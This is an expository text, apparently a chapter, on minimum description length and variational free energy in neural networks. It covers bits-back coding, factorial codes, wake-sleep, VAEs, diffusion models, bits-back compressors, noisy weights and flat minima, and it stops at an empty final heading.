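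F = −log2 p(x) + D(q‖posterior)

The minimum free energy is the length that the Bayesian mixture code gives to x, except that the average is over hidden codes instead of parameter values. At this minimum, bits-back coding therefore recovers all the code length wasted by using separate codewords.

If two codes have energies of 10 bits each, Z is 2^(−10) + 2^(−10) = 2^(−9), and the minimum is 9 bits, as before. If the energies are 10 and 12 bits, the first code has four times the weight of the second, so the Boltzmann probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares these probabilities with three other choices.

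| How the sender chooses | Expected bits sent | Bits recovered | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 10-bit code | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Either code with probability 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 10-bit code with probability 0.8 | 10.4 | 0.72 | 9.68 |
| Always the 12-bit code | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Using the longer code a fifth of the time shortens the description by about a third of a bit. Under the Boltzmann distribution, both codes also have the same net length of 9.68 bits, because each use of the 10-bit code returns 0.32 bits and each use of the 12-bit code returns 2.32. Frey and Hinton turned the argument into a working algorithm in *Efficient stochastic source coding and an application to a Bayesian network* and showed that it can use fewer bits than always picking the shortest codeword.

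If there is a single group of hidden units with one active at a time, the model is a mixture of Gaussians, with one bell-shaped cluster per unit. As Hinton and Zemel acknowledge, a sender could then reach the same known result more directly by encoding x using the probability p(x) that the mixture gives it. The free-energy form becomes useful when there are too many codes to add up, because F is a valid description length for any distribution q, including one chosen because it is easy to compute.

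### How far the link to physics goes

In thermodynamics, Helmholtz free energy is

F = U − TS

where U is the average energy of a system, T its temperature and S its entropy. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, describe it as the maximum work that can be extracted from a system at constant temperature and volume. If all the molecules in a box move to the left, they can drive a turbine. If the same energy takes the form of random motion in all directions, only part of it can become work.

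At equilibrium, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and Boltzmann's constant, k, converts it into units of energy. The system is nearly always in its lowest-energy states at low temperatures, but spreads over many states at high temperatures. *Variational Inference and Learning in Directed Graphical Models* (Hinton, 2013) uses water to illustrate the trade-off between having low energy and having many possible arrangements. Water molecules have less energy as ice, but can be arranged in vastly more ways as a liquid. As the temperature rises past the freezing point, the form with the lower free energy changes from ice to liquid water.

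Codes behave in the same way. Suppose one code for an image takes 10 bits and sixteen others take 12 bits each. Choosing evenly among the sixteen recovers 4 bits, so together they are equivalent to a single 8-bit code. The best policy uses one of the 12-bit codes 80% of the time.

The mathematical correspondence is exact. In *An introduction to thermodynamic integration and application to dynamic causal models*, Aponte, Yao and colleagues (2021) choose units in which kT = 1 and set the energy of each state to minus the logarithm of its joint probability with the data. The equilibrium distribution then equals the posterior, and the free energy equals −log p(x). They use natural logarithms, so lengths are in nats rather than bits and Boltzmann weights are powers of e rather than 2, but the probabilities are the same.

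In coding, the temperature must be 1 because each recovered bit of the file saves exactly one bit of transmission, which gives the entropy a weight of 1. With codes of 10 and 12 bits, the description takes 9.68 bits at this temperature. A Boltzmann distribution at temperature 2 would use the shorter code two thirds of the time, and the description would take 9.75 bits. At temperature 1/2, the sender would use the shorter code 94% of the time, and the description would take 9.79 bits.

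However, this free energy has no physical content. Its energies are measured in bits, not joules, no heat flows between the codes and their surroundings, and nobody can extract work by lowering F. The computer that runs the network has a temperature and consumes power, but neither appears in the formula. Physics also gives no reason to expect a network to approach the minimum of F unless a training algorithm makes it do so. Gottwald and Braun stress that the free energy used in statistical inference shares little more than its form with the free energy used in physics.

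They also point out that one could design other measures of error that are smallest at the same posterior distribution. The coding argument gives a reason to use F, because the amount by which F exceeds its minimum is the number of bits wasted. Honkela and Valpola make a similar point about the KL divergence, which they consider somewhat ad hoc from a purely Bayesian perspective.

### Factorial codes

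A single group of 24 units with one active at a time has 24 possible codes. Dividing the same units into four groups of six, with one active unit in each group, gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 codes. The decoder adds the contributions of the four active units, so each group can represent a separate feature of the input. Hinton and Zemel call this factorial vector quantisation.

The number of codes grows exponentially with the number of groups. Thirty groups of two units give more than a billion codes, and the exact Boltzmann distribution requires the energy of every one of them for every input. Hinton and Zemel therefore restricted the encoder to factorial distributions, in which the choice in each group is independent of the others:

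q(code) = q_1(unit in group 1) × q_2(unit in group 2) × …

For thirty groups of two, the encoder has to output only 60 probabilities, and an ordinary feed-forward network can compute them in one pass.

The posterior is usually not factorial. Suppose either of two groups could supply a line in the image, but the copy would be too dark if both did. Given the image, the right choice in one group depends on the choice in the other. A factorial encoder can't represent this dependence, so F exceeds −log2 p(x) by the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the posterior. F is still the length of a real but inefficient description, so it is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description available with this decoder.

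Training lowers this bound by adjusting the recognition weights to bring q closer to the posterior. It also adjusts the generative weights, which can make the data more probable or make the posterior more nearly factorial, so that the encoder approximates it better. As Hinton explains, F is a compromise between the model's fit to the data and the encoder's accuracy. A step that lowers F may therefore reduce the probability of the data if the encoder's accuracy improves by more.

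In *Factorial Learning and the EM Algorithm*, Ghahramani investigated how much such approximations lose in the same architecture. The data were images of 4 by 4 pixels, each combining a horizontal and a vertical line, and the network had two groups of four units. One version estimated the posterior by random sampling, and its error stopped falling at about three samples per group. A factorial approximation updated only once per image also did quite well. The problem was very small, so the results are weak evidence about networks with many interacting groups.

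Ghahramani also explained why the approximation is safer here than in Boltzmann machines, an earlier kind of network based on statistical physics. A Boltzmann machine is trained to minimise the difference between two free energies, and replacing both with upper bounds does not necessarily give an upper bound on the difference. In the factorial network the second free energy is constant, so an upper bound on the first also gives an upper bound on the difference.

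The calculation of F for training is also simple. Separating the two parts of the energy gives

F = expected reconstruction cost + D(q‖π)

The divergence from the prior π is the net code cost, meaning the bits needed to name the code minus the bits recovered. If both q and π are factorial, it is a sum of one term per group. The expected reconstruction cost seems to require averaging over all codes, but with linear output units there is a short cut. For output j, let y_j be the average copy and V_j its variance due to the random choice of code. The expected squared error is then

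(x_j − y_j)² + V_j

The variances of independent groups add up, so the network can compute this exactly without sampling any codes.

Early in training, the encoder uses almost the same spread-out distribution for every input, so the codes have little to do with the inputs. The net number of bits needed for the codes is close to zero, and nearly all the information is in the residuals. As the decoder improves, the encoder can shorten the total description by using more concentrated distributions that differ between inputs. These add bits to the codes but remove more bits from the residuals.

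### Results on splines and paired patterns

Hinton and Zemel tested the method on 200 images of 8 by 12 pixels. Each image showed a blurred, grey-scale spline, which is a smooth curve, drawn through five control points with fixed horizontal positions and random heights. Each image therefore had 96 pixels but only five degrees of freedom. After training, each of the four groups of six units represented the curve's height in one of the four segments between neighbouring control points.

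For new images generated in the same way, the factorial network needed about 18 bits for the reconstruction and 7 for the code, 25 in all. A single group of 24 units needed 36 bits for the reconstruction and 4 for the code, 40 in all. Its code could not have used many more bits, since a choice among 24 units carries at most 4.6. Four separate groups, each trained on its own vertical slice of the image, needed about 5 bits more than the factorial network because they could not blend the segments smoothly. A linear network with 24 hidden units needed slightly fewer bits than the factorial network for the reconstruction but many more for the code.

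The reconstruction figures must leave out the constant terms, because with 96 pixels and rounding no coarser than σ, those terms alone would exceed 120 bits. If all the networks use the same σ and rounding, the constant terms are equal and the differences between networks are still meaningful. However, 25 bits would not be enough to transmit an image exactly.

An unofficial re-run, cybertronai's *Spline images & factorial VQ*, found a similar advantage, with 22 bits for the factorial network and 65 for the single group. The factorial network also did better with four other random seeds. These bit counts are not comparable with the original ones, partly because the re-run assumed a residual variance of 0.0225 where Hinton and Zemel used 0.1, so the same squared error takes more than four times as many bits. The weight on the code cost also had to start low and rise gradually in the re-run,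 because otherwise the encoder gave every image the same code.

A second experiment, which Hinton and Zemel report in the longer paper, shows more directly what a factorial code can add. Each input had two halves, and each half was one of 13 binary patterns, giving 169 combinations. A standard vector quantiser would need a unit for every combination. A network with two groups of 15 units learned to use one group for each half, with 13 units active in each group. Its description length was almost exactly the entropy of the data, which is log2 169, or 7.4 bits. When Hinton and Zemel withheld one combination from training, the network still reconstructed it without error. This works because the two halves are independent and the architecture has a group for each.

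The number and size of the groups also mattered. With 30 groups of two units, the network found the 26 patterns and switched off four groups, but it treated every pattern as a separate feature that could be present or absent. It could not use the fact that each half contains exactly one of its 13 patterns, which wastes about 1.4 bits per half.

The representation a network learns also depends on how the sender and receiver agree to encode the hidden activities. Sending each group separately favours independent groups, because any dependence between them makes the message longer than necessary. In *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton also favoured short descriptions, but chose a scheme that encourages overlapping activity. They gave each hidden unit a position in an imaginary low-dimensional space. If the activities form a bump of a standard shape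 in that space, the sender only has to give the position of its centre. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 400 images of a simple shape in random places, and each unit came to respond to the shape in one part of the image.

### The missing cost of the decoder

Hinton and Zemel called the model cost generally very important for MDL, but they left it out of F in all these experiments, arguing that it becomes negligible per input when there is enough data. Ghahramani's summary of the method includes the code length of the weights, but Hinton and Zemel say in the 1993 paper that they ignore it.

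With 200 images this is doubtful. The decoder of the spline network has 24 × 96 weights and 96 further constants, or 2,400 parameters in total. At ½ log2 n bits per parameter, they would take about 9,200 bits. That is 46 bits per image, compared with 25 for the code and residuals. This estimate is rough, since the formula assumes far more data than parameters. By the same formula, the parameters would take less than 1 bit per image at about 17,000 images.

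This omission has little effect on the comparison between the networks. The single group and the linear network also have 24 hidden units, so their decoders have as many weights as the factorial one. The test also used new images, so a decoder that had memorised the training set would have no advantage.

The training objective offers no such protection. Suppose a single group has 200 units, each storing one of the 200 training images. Naming the right unit takes log2 200, or 7.6 bits, and leaves nothing to code in the residuals except the constant terms, so F on the training set is at most 7.6 bits per image. That is far below the 25 bits that the factorial network needed for new images. But the decoder contains 19,200 weights, one for every pixel of every training image. As with the Markov chain that reproduced its own data, the images have moved into the description of the model, which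 F does not include.

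## How do later generative models use the free-energy objective?

The free energy F of an input is the expected number of bits needed to send it using a randomly chosen hidden code, minus the bits the receiver recovers from that choice. F depends on the distribution q from which the sender picks the code and on the parameters θ of the generative model that decodes it. Later methods mostly differ in how they adjust q and θ to lower F.

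### The EM algorithm

Statisticians have used expectation maximisation (EM) to fit models with hidden variables since the 1970s. Suppose a set of measurements comes from two bell-shaped clusters, and nobody recorded which cluster produced which measurement. EM starts from a guess at the two means. The E step computes the posterior probability that each cluster produced each measurement. The M step sets each mean to the average of the measurements, weighted by that cluster's probabilities. The two steps repeat until the means stop changing.

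Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, first drafted in 1993, showed that both steps of EM lower the same function, F. The E step minimises F over q with θ fixed, and the M step minimises F over θ with q fixed. This explains why EM never makes the data less probable. After an E step, q is the exact posterior, so F equals −log2 p(x | θ). The M step cannot raise F, and F is never smaller than −log2 p(x | θ) for the new parameters.

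Neal and Hinton's paper also shows that neither step of the EM algorithm has to minimise F fully. For a whole data set, F is a sum of one term per item, each with its own distribution q, so an algorithm can update q for one item and then adjust θ immediately. They found that this incremental version converged faster than standard EM on a mixture problem. The same reasoning justifies an encoder network that only approximates the posterior, because any change that lowers F shortens a valid description of the data.

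Honkela and Valpola describe EM as a form of bits-back coding in which the distribution q is spread over the values of the hidden variables but puts all its probability on one value of the parameters θ. The receiver therefore recovers bits from the choice of hidden values but none from the choice of parameters.

### The Helmholtz machine

Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks*, applied F to networks with several hidden layers. Each unit is either on or off, and its probability of being on depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. They used the name "Helmholtz machine" for any network that fits a generative model by minimising F, because Hermann von Helmholtz had also suggested that perception relies on a generative model.

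Training alternates between two phases.

1. In the wake phase, the recognition weights convert a real input into a pattern of activity in each hidden layer. The algorithm then adjusts the generative weights to make them more likely to reproduce each layer from the one above.
2. In the sleep phase, the generative weights produce an invented input, or fantasy, from the top layer down. The algorithm then adjusts the recognition weights to make them more likely to recover the hidden activities that produced it.

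In the wake phase, the generative weight from unit k to unit j changes in proportion to s_k(s_j − p_j), where s is 1 for an active unit and 0 otherwise, and p_j is the probability that the generative weights gave to unit j being active.

The wake phase lowers F on average, because the entropy of q doesn't depend on the generative weights. The sleep phase doesn't descend F exactly, because it trains the encoder on samples from the generative model, which look little like the data early in training, and because it minimises D(posterior‖q) instead of the D(q‖posterior) that appears in F.

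In the earlier example, either of two hidden units can supply a line in an image. A code that uses one of them has an energy of 10 bits, and a code that uses both or neither has an energy of 20 bits. The posterior gives each one-unit code a probability of almost one half, which makes F about 9 bits. A factorial encoder does best by using the same unit nearly every time, which makes F about 10 bits. But in the fantasies that look like this image, each unit is on half the time, so the sleep phase trains the encoder to turn each one on with probability one half. The encoder then uses both or neither half the time. The expected energy is 15 bits and the entropy is 2 bits, so F is 13 bits.

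The wake phase limits this loss by favouring generative weights whose posterior is nearly factorial. When Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on two million 4-by-4-pixel images of horizontal or vertical bars, D(q‖posterior) ended at only 0.08 bits.

They also trained one network for each of the ten digits, using 700 handwritten examples per digit, each reduced to 8 by 8 black or white pixels. A code based only on how often each pixel is on needed 59.0 bits for a new image. The best of the ten networks needed 33.8 bits, including 3.3 bits to identify the network. Classifying each new digit by the network that gave it the shortest description had an error rate of 4.8%. A conventional supervised network had an error rate of 5.6%, even though its designers used the test data to choose its size and training time.

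These lengths do not include the generative weights. Each network has about 1,400 generative parameters. At ½ log2 n bits each, they would add roughly 10 bits per training image. The networks would still need fewer bits than the pixel-frequency code, though the formula is unreliable with so few images per parameter.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that minimising free energy could serve as a unifying theory of neural dynamics, and *Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019) sets out the idea mathematically. His free energy is the same quantity as F, which can be used as a description length whether or not his theory is true.

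### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, found a way to train the encoder and decoder together on F itself. Their variational autoencoder, or VAE, uses a vector z of real numbers as its hidden code. Its objective has the same two parts as Hinton and Zemel's:

F = expected value of [−log p(x | z)] + D(q(z | x)‖p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the net code length. Researchers usually describe training as maximising −F, which they call the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it is never greater than log p(x).

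Unlike in a two-part code, the sender can round z as finely as they like without lengthening the description. Finer rounding means z takes more bits to specify, but the sender also uses that many more random bits to choose z, and the receiver recovers them.

In the standard VAE, the prior p(z) makes every coordinate an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each coordinate. Under q, the expected value of ln q for one coordinate is −½(ln 2π + 1 + ln σ_j²), and that of −ln p is ½(ln 2π + μ_j² + σ_j²). Adding these gives the KL divergence without any sampling:

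D = ½ × sum over j of (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²) nats

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 matches the prior and adds nothing to the description length. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.3 bits, and halving that standard deviation adds almost exactly another bit.

The reconstruction cost is harder to minimise. Hinton and Zemel could calculate its average exactly because their decoder was linear, but a non-linear decoder requires sampling, and a network cannot pass derivatives back through a random choice. Kingma and Welling therefore wrote the sample as

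z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j

where ε_j is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This step is known as reparameterisation. All the randomness is now in ε_j, which doesn't depend on the encoder, and z_j is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes how the cost changes with each weight, can therefore train the encoder.

An older method multiplies the cost of each sampled code by the derivative of that code's log probability. This avoids differentiating through the sample, but the estimates are very noisy. For example, if the cost is z², with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the derivative of the expected cost with respect to μ is 2. Estimates from both methods average 2, but the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.2 with reparameterisation and 10.7 with the older method. The older method would therefore need nearly 3,000 times as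 many samples for the same accuracy.

On images of handwritten digits and faces, the VAE converged faster than wake-sleep in every experiment and reached a lower F. One sample of ε per image was enough when each update used 100 images. Wake-sleep can still train networks with discrete hidden units, to which this form of reparameterisation doesn't apply.

Kingma and Welling also found that adding unnecessary coordinates to z did not cause overfitting. Zemel and Hinton had anticipated the reason in 1993. If a coordinate of the code has the same value for every input, sending it takes no bits, so a network can shorten its descriptions by keeping the coordinates it doesn't need constant. In a VAE, an unused coordinate follows the prior.

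### Posterior collapse

Sometimes every coordinate follows the prior, so the code carries no information about the input. This is called posterior collapse, and it often happens when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without the code.

The 1,000 coin tosses with 700 heads illustrate this. Suppose z is the coin's bias, with a uniform prior, and the decoder treats the tosses as independent given z. With the exact posterior, z adds about 4 bits and the tosses take 882, so F is 886 bits. A decoder that ignores z and predicts each toss from the earlier ones by Laplace's rule also needs 886 bits. If the encoder's approximation of the posterior adds 2 bits, using z takes 888 bits, so ignoring it gives the shorter description.

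A researcher might hope to find a property like the coin's bias in z. But the second decoder learns the bias from the tosses as it goes along, so stating it in advance does not shorten the total description. Language models and other decoders that predict each item from the preceding ones can infer the topic or style of a text in the same way. A model can therefore compress data very well despite collapse, and a low F does not show that the code is a useful summary of the input.

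Collapse can also occur when the code would eventually save more bits than it uses. At the start of training, the decoder has not learned to use z, so any information in z lengthens the description without improving the reconstruction. The encoder may then stop sending information before the decoder can learn to use it. This would explain why the weight on the code length had to be raised gradually in the re-run of the spline experiment. Another remedy is to weaken the decoder, for instance by hiding some of the preceding words from it, so that it has to rely on z.

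### Weighting the KL term

In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β:

F_β = expected reconstruction cost + β × D(q‖prior)

Setting β, the weight on code length, above 1 is meant to encourage codes in which each coordinate represents a separate property, such as an object's position or size. Each additional bit of code must reduce the reconstruction loss by at least β bits. Coordinates that reduce it by less revert to the prior, and the reconstructions lose detail. A β below 1 has the opposite effect and can help prevent posterior collapse.

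If R_i is the reconstruction length of code i in bits and π_i is its prior probability, the best q for a given β is proportional to π_i × 2^(−R_i/β). In the earlier example, the two codes have energies of 10 and 12 bits. If naming either code takes 1 of those bits, raising β from 1 to 2 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2. The net code length falls from 0.28 to 0.08 bits, but the expected reconstruction length rises from 9.40 to 9.67 bits, so the full description becomes longer. For a given decoder, only β = 1 minimises the description length.

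If a beta-VAE's decoder codes its residuals using a Gaussian with fixed variance σ², changing β, the weight on the KL divergence D, is equivalent to changing that variance. For a residual r, minimising r²/(2σ²) + βD gives the same result as minimising r²/(2βσ²) + D. A beta-VAE with β = 4 is therefore an ordinary VAE that assumes residuals with twice the standard deviation. It minimises a description length, but with a decoder that treats more of the image's detail as noise.

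### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, minimise a related bound with an encoder that has nothing to learn. The encoder adds a little Gaussian noise to an image x_0 at each of perhaps 1,000 steps, until the final version x_T is almost pure noise. The hidden code is the whole sequence of noisy images. A network learns the reverse steps, each of which turns x_t into the slightly cleaner x_(t−1). The free energy is the expected value of

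D(q(x_T | x_0)‖p(x_T)) + sum over t from 2 to T of D(q(x_(t−1) | x_t, x_0)‖p(x_(t−1) | x_t)) − log p(x_0 | x_1)

The first term is close to zero, because x_T looks much the same for every image. The two distributions in each term of the sum are usually Gaussian with the same fixed variance, so their divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice that variance. The network can minimise this divergence by learning to predict the noise in x_t, which makes training an ordinary regression problem.

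F weights prediction errors differently at different noise levels. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel found that a model trained with equal weights produced better-looking images. Equal weights put less emphasis than F does on the least noisy steps, where the network fills in fine detail. As with the beta-VAE, the designers gave up some compression for another goal, in this case image quality.

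### Working compressors

Brendan Frey extended the bits-back algorithm in *Free energy coding* (Frey and Hinton, 1996) by chaining inputs together, so that the compressed form of one image supplies the random bits for choosing the code of the next. The receiver recovers these bits only after decoding the later image, and needs them to decode the earlier one, so the last image has to be decoded first. Frey used arithmetic coding, which decodes items in the order they were encoded, and working around this mismatch typically wasted between 2 and 32 bits per image.

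Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, solved the problem with asymmetric numeral systems, a coding method that Jarek Duda had developed. It stores the message as a stack, so the last item in is the first one out. To add an image x, the sender

1. removes bits from the top of the stack and uses them to pick z, which shortens the message by −log2 q(z | x) bits;
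2. encodes x using the decoder's probabilities, which adds −log2 p(x | z) bits;
3. encodes z using the prior, which adds −log2 p(z) bits.

On average the message grows by F. The receiver performs the same steps in reverse and puts the borrowed bits back on the stack.

Townsend and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained small VAEs on the training images and compressed the test images. The table gives the results in bits per pixel.

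| Method | Black-and-white digits | Greyscale digits |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 8 |
| PNG | 0.78 | 2.79 |
| gzip | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| bz2 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| VAE with bits-back | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| F of the VAE | 0.19 | 1.39 |

The message lengths were within about 1% of F, which confirms that a VAE's training objective is an achievable code length. The messages were clearly shorter than those from bz2, a general-purpose compressor, for black-and-white images, but only very slightly shorter for greyscale ones. Part of the gap between F and the message length exists because the borrowed bits are not perfectly random. They come from encoding earlier codes with the prior, and the encoder's codes do not follow the prior exactly, even when averaged over all images.

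Starting the stack took about 400 random bits, compared with about 149 bits for a whole black-and-white digit, but this is negligible over the 10,000 test images. *HiLLoC* (2019) later applied the method to deeper image models, and *Lossless compression with state space models using bits back coding* (2021) applied it to sequences. *Random Edge Coding* (2023) applied bits-back to a single large graph, a network of points joined by edges. The order of the edges does not matter, so the sender's choice of order can carry other bits. For 1,000 distinct edges, this saves up to about 8,500 bits.

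Bits-back requires the receiver to reconstruct the input exactly, because the receiver must run the encoder on it to recover the borrowed bits. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) reviews relative entropy coding, which also works for lossy compression, where some detail is discarded. The sender and receiver share a list of random draws from the prior. The sender selects a draw so that the result follows q, then transmits its position in the list. This takes little more than D(q‖prior) bits and needs no bits back, but finding a suitable draw can take a lot of computation.

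The MNIST results assume that the receiver already has the trained networks. In Hinton and Zemel's thought experiment, the receiver can obtain the encoder by repeating the training afterwards, but this doesn't work with chaining because the receiver needs the encoder from the first image onwards. For the black-and-white digits, the encoder and decoder together have about 170,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, these would add 544 bits per test image, far more than the roughly 47 bits that the VAE saves compared with bz2. The VAE would give the shorter total description only after about 100,000 images, unless the sender could describe the parameters in fewer bits.

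## Can a neural network be trained to have a short description?

To stop a network from storing its training data in its weights, the training objective has to include the number of bits needed to describe those weights. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) did this for supervised networks, which learn to map inputs to known outputs. In its set-up, a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, but only the sender has the outputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights, followed by its error on each training case. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and uses the errors to correct its outputs.

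### Weight decay as a two-part code

The simplest scheme encodes each weight in the same way as Hinton and Zemel's residuals, using a bell curve with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ_w. If the errors have a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the part of the description length that training can change is, in nats,

sum of (error)²/(2σ²) + sum of w²/(2σ_w²)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the squared error plus σ²/σ_w² times the sum of the squared weights. This is weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting. Practitioners usually find the multiplier on the squared weights by trial and error, but in the coding scheme it is the ratio of the two variances.

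This code is crude because it gives every weight the same fine precision, even when the network doesn't need it. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits". If a network works equally well with a weight rounded to the nearest quarter, sending that weight to the nearest thousandth wastes about 8 bits.

### Noisy weights

Their solution was to replace each weight by a bell curve Q with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ_q, and to train both numbers. The sender draws a precise value from Q and encodes it using a prior P. As with the hidden code of a VAE, the receiver recovers the random bits used for the draw, so the net cost of the weight is the KL divergence D(Q‖P). If P has mean 0 and standard deviation σ_p, this is

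D = ln(σ_p/σ_q) + (σ_q² + μ² − σ_p²)/(2σ_p²) nats

Doubling a small σ_q saves about one bit, but noisier weights make the outputs less accurate, so the errors take more bits.

The best noise level depends on how sharply the loss curves. If changing the weight by a small amount d from its mean adds ½hd² nats to the loss on the whole training set, noise adds ½hσ_q² on average. The total is smallest when σ_q² = 1/(h + 1/σ_p²), and the weight then adds

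½ ln(1 + hσ_p²) + μ²/(2σ_p²) nats

A weight that has no effect on the loss has h = 0, and if its mean is also 0, it adds nothing to the description length. For a weight that does affect the loss, h grows in proportion to the number of training cases n, so the description length grows by ½ log2 n bits, the usual MDL penalty for a parameter. Counting parameters therefore overstates the description length of a network in which many weights have little effect on the loss.

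Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected squared error without sampling for a network with one layer of hidden units and linear outputs. They looked up the mean and variance of each hidden unit's output in a table. They assumed that the noise in different weights is independent, which, like using a factorial encoder, can make the description longer than necessary.

### The peptide experiment

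A single bell curve is a poor code for weights that cluster around several values. Hinton and van Camp therefore used a mixture of five Gaussians as the prior, and let training adjust their means, variances and proportions. If π_i is the proportion of Gaussian i and G_i is the KL divergence of a weight's distribution from it, the weight takes

−ln(sum over i of π_i e^(−G_i)) nats

This is the minimum free energy of a system whose states are the five Gaussians, with energies G_i − ln π_i. The sender chooses a Gaussian at random, and the receiver recovers the bits used for that choice too.

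The task was to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. The network had four hidden units and 521 weights, but only 105 training cases. Hinton and van Camp tested it on 420 other cases. The table gives the squared error relative to the error from always guessing the mean.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on part of the training set | 0.317 |
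| Network, gradually increased weight decay tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, squared-weight penalty tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Network, noisy weights and mixture prior | 0.286 |

The noisy network was selected from five runs because it had the shortest description, so the test data played no part in the choice. Limiting the information in the weights clearly prevented severe overfitting. But the advantage over well-tuned weight decay is small and comes from a single data set, on which a penalised linear model did almost as well.

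These results also depended on the training schedule. When Hinton and van Camp counted the full description length of the weights from the start, the weights quickly all became equal and negative, and the network predicted the mean every time from its output bias. To avoid this, they multiplied the description length of the weights by 0.05 at first and raised the multiplier to 1 in stages. The network that always predicted the mean, with a relative error of about 1, had the shortest total description of all the solutions they found. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their method of describing the weights.

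The small data set helps to explain the result. With 105 cases, reducing the relative error from 1 to 0.286 saves about 95 bits in describing the errors, or somewhat more if the training error is lower than the test error. For a useful network to shorten the total description, its weights would have to take fewer bits than this to describe, which is less than a fifth of a bit per weight. Hinton and van Camp also didn't count the bits needed to describe the mixture prior's 14 free parameters. With a better code for the weights, the useful network might have had the shorter total description. With this code, the gradual schedule worked by stopping the optimiser from reaching the minimum of its objective.

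### Flat minima

The formula for noisy weights implies that a network takes fewer bits to describe if its loss changes little when the weights change. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a training method that does not require choosing a prior, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight settings that all have a similarly small error, so the sender can state the weights imprecisely and still land inside it.

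Flat-minimum search looks for a box in weight space within which the error stays tolerable. It minimises the training error plus a multiple of the sum of −log Δ_i, where Δ_i is how far weight i can move in either direction within the box. One test used 200 noisy points that a network had to classify by the sign of one coordinate. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.22 percentage points above this limit on average, and flat-minimum search only 0.08 points above it. The search also switched off all but one of the hidden units. It also did better than weight decay on German stock market data, though one of those training sets had only 24 examples.

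Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a basic objection. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling all the weights into a layer of such units and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Yet the incoming weights can now tolerate errors twice as large, and the outgoing ones only half as large. With 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, the sum of −log2 Δ_i falls by 90 bits. Repeating the step saves another 90 bits each time, without limit. (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used sigmoid units, for which this rescaling does change the function.)

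Measures based on the curvature of the loss have the same problem. For example, a network with one hidden unit and two weights can be trained to output 1 for an input of 1. If both weights are 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature in the steepest direction is 2. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 raises the curvature to about 100 but leaves the function, and therefore its accuracy on new data, unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make this curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum where it is not zero.

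As Dinh and colleagues point out, the objection doesn't apply to the KL divergence in the same way. Rescaling the weights and the prior together leaves D(Q‖P) unchanged. If the prior is fixed, rescaling does change the description length, but it can shorten it only by a limited amount. Enlarging the 100 weights reduces the bits needed for their precision only logarithmically, while the term μ²/(2σ_p²) grows with the square of the scale. The sum of −log Δ_i can fall without limit because it omits this term.

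Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, make a similar reply. Weight decay penalises the pair (10, 0.1) about 50 times as much as the pair (1, 1), so training with it does not treat them as equivalent. They measure flatness by the soft rank of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If h_i are its eigenvalues (its curvatures along perpendicular directions) and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, the soft rank is

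sum over i of h_i/(h_i + λ)

A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is much larger than λ, and almost 0 if it is much smaller. With λ = 0.01, the soft rank in the example is 0.995 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.9999 for (10, 0.1), although the curvature differs by a factor of 50. Under certain conditions, one of which is that the network's predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, the generalisation gap multiplied by the number of training cases approaches the soft rank. The soft rank then plays the role that the parameter count plays in AIC.

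Another reply is to measure the size of a change in the weights by its effect on the network's predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information for this. In theory, rescaling leaves the resulting sharpness exactly the same, but this is not true of the estimate computed in practice. On two standard data sets, the estimate tracked accuracy on new images more closely than ordinary sharpness did. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), a measure that is unchanged by one kind of rescaling may still change under another, such as rescaling individual neurons.

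Flatness also inspired sharpness-aware minimisation, a widely used training method that has improved accuracy in many experiments. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that some researchers dispute that the method finds flatter minima, so its success is not clear evidence for the description-length argument.

### Universal codes for Transformers

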